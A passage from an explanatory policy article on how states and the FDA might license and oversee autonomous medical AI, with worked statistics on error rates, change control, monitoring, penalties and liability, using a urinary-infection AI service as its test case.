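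The bill also makes it hard to tighten the rules later. The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board, with four health professionals, four experts in fields such as technology or ethics, and one member of the public. Any general rule that materially restricted what AI companies could do, or made it harder to enter the market, would need six votes, one more than the health professionals and the public member have together. The official would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy.

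Existing licensing boards would also lose influence, because they could not use discipline or rules to restrict professionals' lawful reliance on a licensed AI. A medical board could still investigate a doctor's own misconduct, but it might have trouble punishing a doctor who accepted the AI's diagnosis without thinking. That conflicts with the FSMB's view that a doctor should be able to explain why an AI's recommendation suited the patient. Cicero wants to prevent professionals from using safety rules to protect their incomes, which is a reasonable concern. Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions serve the economic interests of AI companies.

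*The AI Clinical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute's memo for legislators, says the provisional period "allows the Medical Board to verify safety data before granting full access", but Version 2.0 gives that job to the licensing official. The memo may describe an earlier draft, but a legislator who read only the memo would think that doctors on the medical board had more control than they do.

Bergman would move the judgement about competence to the federal government. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department and fund it through fees from developers. Bodies that oversee residency training, hospital accreditation and specialty certification would help set the benchmarks. States could not overrule the office's certification, but they would still control matters such as scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

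A federal office could afford expertise that most state boards lack, and a developer would not need to prove an AI's competence separately to each of the 50 states. The plan's weakness is that it depends on Congress. Bergman says an executive order would not be enough, since only Congress can override state law. Until Congress acts, he wants states to avoid certifying AI's competence themselves, which leaves them few ways to authorise an AI to work alone.

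### Who supervises the AI and who pays for harm

Under Cicero's highest grade of licence, nobody has to review individual cases. The company must appoint a doctor as medical director to oversee its safety procedures and the rules for referring patients to humans. But the appointment does not count as practising medicine on those patients or by itself make the doctor liable for the AI's mistakes. Bihorac objects that software makes the decision while the only doctor involved is shielded from responsibility for it.

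The objection is only partly convincing. States already license hospitals and pharmacies, and an injured patient may be better off suing an insured company than a doctor who never saw the case. Cicero's bill makes such suits easier by giving the company the same basic duty to the patient as a human professional. But hospitals and pharmacies also employ licensed people who can lose their licences for making bad decisions. Garfield has such people, but a fully autonomous medical service might have only its medical director.

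The bill's example of suitable insurance is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, similar to a policy for one specialist. But software can repeat the same mistake with every patient. If the company's AI failed to ask about back pain and 100 patients each suffered $100,000 of harm, the claims would total $10 million. The bill directs the official to consider the number of patients, so a careful official would require much more insurance than the example. The bill also requires a bond of at least $50,000, but that minimum would cover only half of one patient's claim.

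During the provisional period, the bill limits compensation for pain and other non-economic harm to an amount each state would choose. The limit does not apply to gross negligence or to medical bills and lost earnings. It would therefore most affect people with little income to lose, such as retired patients, who could receive much less than a well-paid worker with the same injury. Patients must acknowledge the limit before a fully autonomous AI treats them, but those with no doctor available would have little choice.

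The AMA would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. The patient might therefore have to work out whether the developer, the clinic or the doctor was at fault before anyone paid compensation. Bergman says the institution that uses the AI should carry "real responsibility". He wants health systems to test a product on their own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that performed worse in use than its developer had reported. The Healthy Technology Act leaves both supervision and compensation to other laws.

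### How a licence would end

In Bergman's plan, the licence expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it. If the regulator does nothing, the AI therefore has to stop, whereas under Cicero's bill inaction can allow an AI to start. An expiry date is especially useful for AI because a model can change between renewals, and better models may make an old standard look low. But an overworked regulator could interrupt patients' care by missing a deadline, so the plan would need a short extension for products with no sign of a problem.

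Cicero relies mainly on monitoring. A licensed company must report serious incidents and send the state a yearly performance report, and the official can suspend it if results get worse. The official can also revoke the licence, but the company can challenge this in court. A company that closes or loses its licence must transfer patients' data to another custodian within 72 hours. This looks like a sensible precaution after the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, whose platform has many users.

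Investigating a mistake might be harder. The bill requires companies to keep a record of each version of their system for two years, so that the state can replay the logic behind a decision. But it exempts parts the company cannot access, and names other companies' general-purpose language models as an example. Many medical products are likely to depend on such models. If the woman's AI had misdiagnosed her, the company might be able to show the instructions it gave the model but not reproduce the model itself.

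The AMA's principle implies that an AI should lose its authority when its performance is no longer good enough. In England, the SRA can withdraw Garfield's authorisation and also discipline the solicitors responsible. The power to discipline solicitors is useful because a company's owners can close it and start another, but a solicitor who has been struck off cannot simply return under a new name.

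### Failed bills, new sandboxes and the medical boards' report

No state has passed Cicero's bill. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Bihorac. The Iowa version would also have licensed a "corporate or legal entity". Supporters have also submitted the bill to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates model laws, mostly among conservative state legislators. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft and becomes official policy only if the group's members and then its board approve it.

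Sandboxes have had more success. Sherman reports that by June 2026 Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted sandboxes that cover health care AI, and seven more states had bills pending. A national coalition is preparing others for the 2027 sessions. Legislators may find a sandbox easier to support because it is temporary and does not make them decide whether a machine can be a health care provider. Texas, for example, lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months without a licence they would otherwise need.

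A sandbox can produce the evidence a permanent licence would require, but only if companies collect it in a comparable form. If one state counts how often doctors agree with an AI and another counts complaints, nobody can combine the results. Bressman wants states to align their standards, though his reason is to limit the patchwork of state policies. He also wants states, rather than developers, to set clear standards.

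The FSMB may help with that. According to its *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the workgroup will examine sandboxes, AI services sold directly to patients and the evidence on their safety, among other topics. It will also draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards on matters such as patient assessment, consent and the standard of care for AI tools. Under Sherman's timetable, it will report to the FSMB's House of Delegates in April 2027. Many state legislatures do most of their work between January and the spring, so some could vote on sandbox or licensing bills before the medical boards have agreed on what to ask for.

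## What licensing would need in order to control AI

A legislature can call an AI's permission a licence without giving regulators much control over the AI. A medical licence works because it belongs to one identifiable person, who has shown evidence of competence and may do only certain things. The board can find out about bad practice, and the doctor has strong reasons to avoid losing the licence. Software differs on all of these points, although some of the differences make it easier to control.

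The AI service that would treat urinary infections without a doctor approving each prescription is a useful test case.

### When a change should require a new approval

When a board licenses a doctor, it knows who will treat patients under that licence. The company behind the infection service, however, could replace its AI model overnight without changing the name or screen that patients see. It could also rewrite the model's instructions, or prompts, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists among the sources of change. A licence for an AI system therefore has to specify which changes end it.

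The FDA already has a way to regulate medical software that changes. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead include a plan in its original application that describes future changes, explains how the manufacturer will test them and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

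The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance recommended that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A significant change that fails its test, or that was never in the plan, probably needs a new application. Selling the changed device without one would generally break federal law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop the sales.

A licensing regulator could adapt this approach. For the infection service, the rules might look like this:

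| Change | What the company must do first |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the payment page | Record the change |
| Adopting a new dose from a revised guideline, as the plan foresaw | Pass the agreed tests and record the results |
| Switching to a different AI model | Repeat every test, and have doctors review the first cases again |
| Treating men, or kidney infections | Apply for a new permission |

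Companies would probably object most to the third row, because developers release new models every few months. But a regulator cannot assume that a newer model is safer. Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement in later ChatGPT models' advice about when to seek care.

Strict rules could also leave a known fault in place while the company waits for permission to fix it. If the AI stopped asking about back pain, the company should be able to correct that the same day. The regulator could allow emergency corrections, require full tests afterward, and let the company return to an approved version at any time.

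A company that uses another company's model may not know when the model changes. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which it asks for comments and does not set policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information, including promises to give notice of updates, but recognises that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A regulator could create an incentive by refusing to approve products whose model supplier will not promise notice.

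Performance can also get worse when nobody has changed the software. If more of the bacteria in an area become resistant to nitrofurantoin, the same prescription will fail more often. The regulator therefore needs to require new tests at fixed intervals as well as after updates.

### What to test, and how many cases to review

The FDA's paper describes an approach to testing based on how doctors train and qualify. A product would first take standardised tests, and the company would then check how it performs in more realistic conditions. The tests would cover the product that patients use, so a high exam score for the underlying model would not be enough.

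The proposed list of skills includes asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early. AI is weak at both, and medical exams have failed to reveal this. One option for the second stage is a conversation with trained actors. The owners of the US medical licensing exam dropped that kind of test for people in 2021, so an AI might have to pass a national test of history-taking that new doctors no longer take.

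The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing "competency" because the word suggests a general ability like a human's. The Chamber wants each product tested on the tasks it is meant to perform. It represents businesses that have an interest in narrower tests, but the evidence supports the Chamber on this point, since models that know a lot of medicine can still fail to ask a patient the right question.

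Even a well-designed test needs enough cases to detect rare mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, and that one case does not affect another. The chance that it handles *n* cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that would make such a clean run happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

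Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the "rule of three", gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate after *n* cases with no errors.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors that limit would allow in a million cases a year |
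|---|---|---|
| 250, as in Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last column shows the highest number of serious errors a year that the evidence cannot rule out, and the real number could be much lower. Ruling out more than ten a year would take 300,000 cases without a serious error. At ten minutes each, one doctor working full time would need almost 29 years to review them. A single serious error among 3,000 cases would raise the upper limit from 1,000 errors a year to about 1,600.

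The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harm is weak evidence of safety unless researchers looked thoroughly for it. If doctors catch only half of the AI's serious errors, 3,000 clean reviews provide as much evidence as 1,500 reviews that catch every error, and the limit doubles to 2,000 errors a year.

There may also be far too few cases for some kinds of patient. Drug safety specialists apply the rule separately to groups such as older people, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Nitrofurantoin works poorly in people with badly damaged kidneys. If only 30 of the 3,000 patients had that problem, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 10 per cent, even with no errors among the 30.

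No doctor finishing residency has proved an error rate below one in 1,000 either. Boards can accept weaker evidence about a doctor than about an AI system partly because one doctor treats relatively few people.

### One mistake repeated across a million patients

Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 women with urinary symptoms a year, and one AI sees another million. In each group of a million, 20,000 women have a kidney infection that the doctor or AI will miss without asking about fever and back pain. If each doctor misses one of these infections a year, the doctors miss 1,000 in total. If the AI fails to ask one in 20 of these women, it also misses 1,000, so the doctors and the AI are equally safe on average.

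If one doctor stops asking the question for 30 days, one or two women with kidney infections will go without the right treatment. If a faulty update makes the AI stop asking for 30 days, about 1,640 will. A woman who doubts her doctor can also see another, who may remember to ask, but a second clinic that uses the same AI will repeat the mistake.

A fault in an AI is easier to correct than the habits of 1,000 doctors, because the company can fix it everywhere at once. But the fault may be harder to notice. If the AI works in 1,000 clinics, each clinic will see only one or two missed infections in a given month, which looks like ordinary bad luck. Only someone who combines the clinics' records will see the pattern, so a regulator that waited for individual complaints could easily miss it.

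The company could limit the damage by giving each update to 1 per cent of patients first. In 30 days, the faulty version would assess about 820 women and miss about 16 kidney infections. Doctors could review all 820 cases before anyone else received the update.

### Keeping an AI to its task and watching what it does

A full medical licence covers all of medicine, and boards rely partly on hospitals and doctors' own caution to keep surgeons from practising psychiatry. An AI's permission would need to be much narrower. Lovén compares this with aviation, where a pilot's certificate is separate from the "type rating" for a particular aircraft. An AI could be given only the equivalent of type ratings, so permission to treat urinary infections would not let it treat acne.

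Software can enforce some limits very reliably. The infection service could block every drug except nitrofurantoin, whatever the model recommended. Innolitics describes UpDoc, the FDA-cleared insulin agent, as a conversational AI built around a fixed medical procedure.

Limits on which patients the AI treats are harder to enforce. A woman with a kidney infection is outside the service's scope, but the AI can identify her as such only if its questions cover back pain and fever. The FDA's proposed tests would check whether an AI stays within its task over a long conversation, and would also count needless refusals as failures. Sharp legal boundaries can also create bad incentives. The Chamber warns that manufacturers may design products to fall just inside a less regulated category. The Cicero Institute's exemption for AI that only suggests a treatment carries the same risk.

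Regulators could monitor an AI much more closely than they monitor doctors. Boards learn about most bad practice from complaints because nobody records every consultation, whereas a company can log everything its AI says. The Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation (CLEAR), an association of professional regulators, wants regulators to require such logs and a clearly identified person or organisation responsible for anything an AI does.

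The FDA is considering whether to accept less evidence before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, strongly supports the idea and argues that a study before launch tests only one version at one time. This argument has some force. If independent doctors reviewed 5 per cent of a million cases a year and found no serious errors, the upper limit would be about 60 serious errors a year across all the cases. Few companies could meet that standard before launch.

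But monitoring finds serious mistakes only after they have affected patients, so it cannot replace tests for dangers that a company can foresee. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A log also ends when the conversation does, so a patient who went to hospital two days later may look like a success unless someone checks what happened to her. The regulator should choose which cases to review, because a company could leave out the embarrassing ones.

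### Whom a penalty would influence

Fear of losing a licence may make a doctor more careful, but it won't affect a model, so a penalty has to influence the people who decide how much testing to pay for. Suppose the infection service charges $20 for each of its million consultations a year. A $10,000 fine, the Illinois maximum for one violation of its AI therapy ban, would equal less than five hours of income. A 30-day suspension would cost the company about $1.6 million.

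Suspension would also cut off about 82,000 patients, so a regulator might hesitate to do it even with good reason. Having less drastic options ready would help, such as making the company return to an older version or send patients to doctors.

Boards check a disciplinary database before they license a doctor, which makes it harder for doctors to escape a bad record by moving to another state. A similar database for AI would have to record the underlying model and the people in charge as well as the brand. Otherwise, a company that lost its permission could relaunch the same system under a new name.

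### How far a licensing board's power reaches

A medical board can discipline a doctor for relying on a bad AI system, but that may not affect the company that made it. Sherman told regulators that their authority covers the licence holder, and that whether it covers the tool "is a statutory question". California has partly answered that question by letting its boards pursue companies whose AI falsely implies that it is licensed. Pennsylvania's board is relying on an older ban on unlicensed practice, which would do little against a company that held an AI licence and broke its terms.

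Many boards would also struggle to use wider powers. Only 24 of the 63 boards whose minutes Sherman reviewed had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and few had gone much beyond discussion. New Mexico has a standing subcommittee on AI, and West Virginia has set up a temporary committee. North Dakota has bought an AI tool to help with its investigations, but this does not involve supervising medical AI. The count of 24 may miss work by boards' staff that the minutes don't record, and it treats a board that discussed AI once the same as one that discusses it every month. CLEAR warns that smaller regulators may lack technical staff.

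One national laboratory could test each version of the infection service and send the results to every state board, much as the NBME and FSMB provide one exam for all the medical boards. Each state would still decide whether to let the service operate.

Congress could take some of these powers away. Boards get their authority from state law, and federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Sherman warned in August 2026 of active proposals to restrict state regulation of AI. A broad ban on state AI rules might leave a board able to punish a doctor for trusting the infection service but unable to act against the service itself. Bergman, who wants federal certification, told Penn LDI that overriding state rules is acceptable only if Congress replaces them with "a real federal standard".

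### Boards and companies both have interests to protect

Giving boards more power could also let professionals shut out cheaper competitors. In the 2000s, North Carolina dentists complained about businesses that charged less than dentists did to whiten teeth. The state's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Most of the complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

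The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal restraint on competition, and in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld its position in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. A state agency can normally claim immunity from antitrust law, but the court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession has that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. If a board of practising doctors ordered the infection service to close, the order would therefore be safer if an official outside the profession reviewed it and had the power to overturn it.

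A 2014 study by Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca found that lawyers complain about unauthorized practice of law more often than consumers do. This suggests that the complaints a board receives are a poor guide to where the public is in most danger. It does not prove that unlicensed advice is harmless, because clients may never learn that the advice was wrong.

AI companies have interests too. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, wants industry to help set the FDA's evaluation standards. Innolitics says moving tests from before launch to after would save companies money. Either may be right about what is best for patients, but a standard written mainly by companies deserves as much suspicion as one written mainly by doctors.

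A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the pass mark before anyone applies and giving most of the votes to people with no stake in the result. The FDA's paper suggests that the experts who grade an AI's answers should be independent of the company and the model's developer. These experts could also grade doctors' answers to the same cases, without knowing which answers came from the AI. That would make it harder to demand more of an AI than of the doctors it competes with, or to excuse mistakes that no doctor would make.

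### What other controls do better than a licence

Regulators, hospitals and courts already control medical AI in other ways, several of which suit software better than a professional licence does:

| Control | Advantage over a licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | Applies to a tested version and reaches its manufacturer nationwide | Covers only products intended for medical use |
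| Joint Commission certification | Considers how a whole organisation uses AI | Losing it does not make an AI system unlawful |
| Hospital approval | Can test the AI on local patients and stop using it the same day | Does not cover services sold directly to patients |
| Insurance | Can charge more for riskier products | Insurers have few past claims to judge from |
| Liability | Compensates injured patients | Works only after harm, which patients must prove |

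The FDA has the best tools for identity and evidence, since it can tie its permission to a particular version and has already authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. But its strictest form of approval can weaken another control, the ability of patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a device approved this way, unless the manufacturer broke federal requirements. Most devices go through a lighter review that leaves more room for lawsuits.

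Hospitals are better placed than licensing boards to watch how an AI system works in practice. They already decide which procedures each of their doctors may perform, and Bressman asks what it would mean to do the same for AI. Sherman reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began a certification for the responsible use of AI. The certification could encourage hospitals to check the AI products they buy, although a small hospital may have no more technical staff than a small licensing board.

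Insurance could give companies a reason to improve between inspections, because a safer product should cost less to insure. But an insurer that covers 1,000 doctors can expect a fairly steady number of claims, while one that covers a single AI might pay nothing for years and then face 1,640 claims from one update. Some insurers may refuse that risk or cap payouts at a low amount, which is one reason for regulators to require minimum coverage.

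A licence is still the better tool for stopping a company from treating patients before anyone has checked its product. It can also give the public one register to consult and one place to complain. A state could use licences for those purposes and require holders to have FDA authorisation, independent monitoring and adequate insurance. State boards could do that job without having to test every model themselves.

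Even this combination might not cover the general chatbot that first told the woman she had an infection. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a developer can argue that it never offered the chatbot for diagnosis. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on its paper but had not turned it into policy by early November. No hospital chose the chatbot for her either. If its advice harmed her, a lawsuit against the developer might be the only one of these controls she could use.
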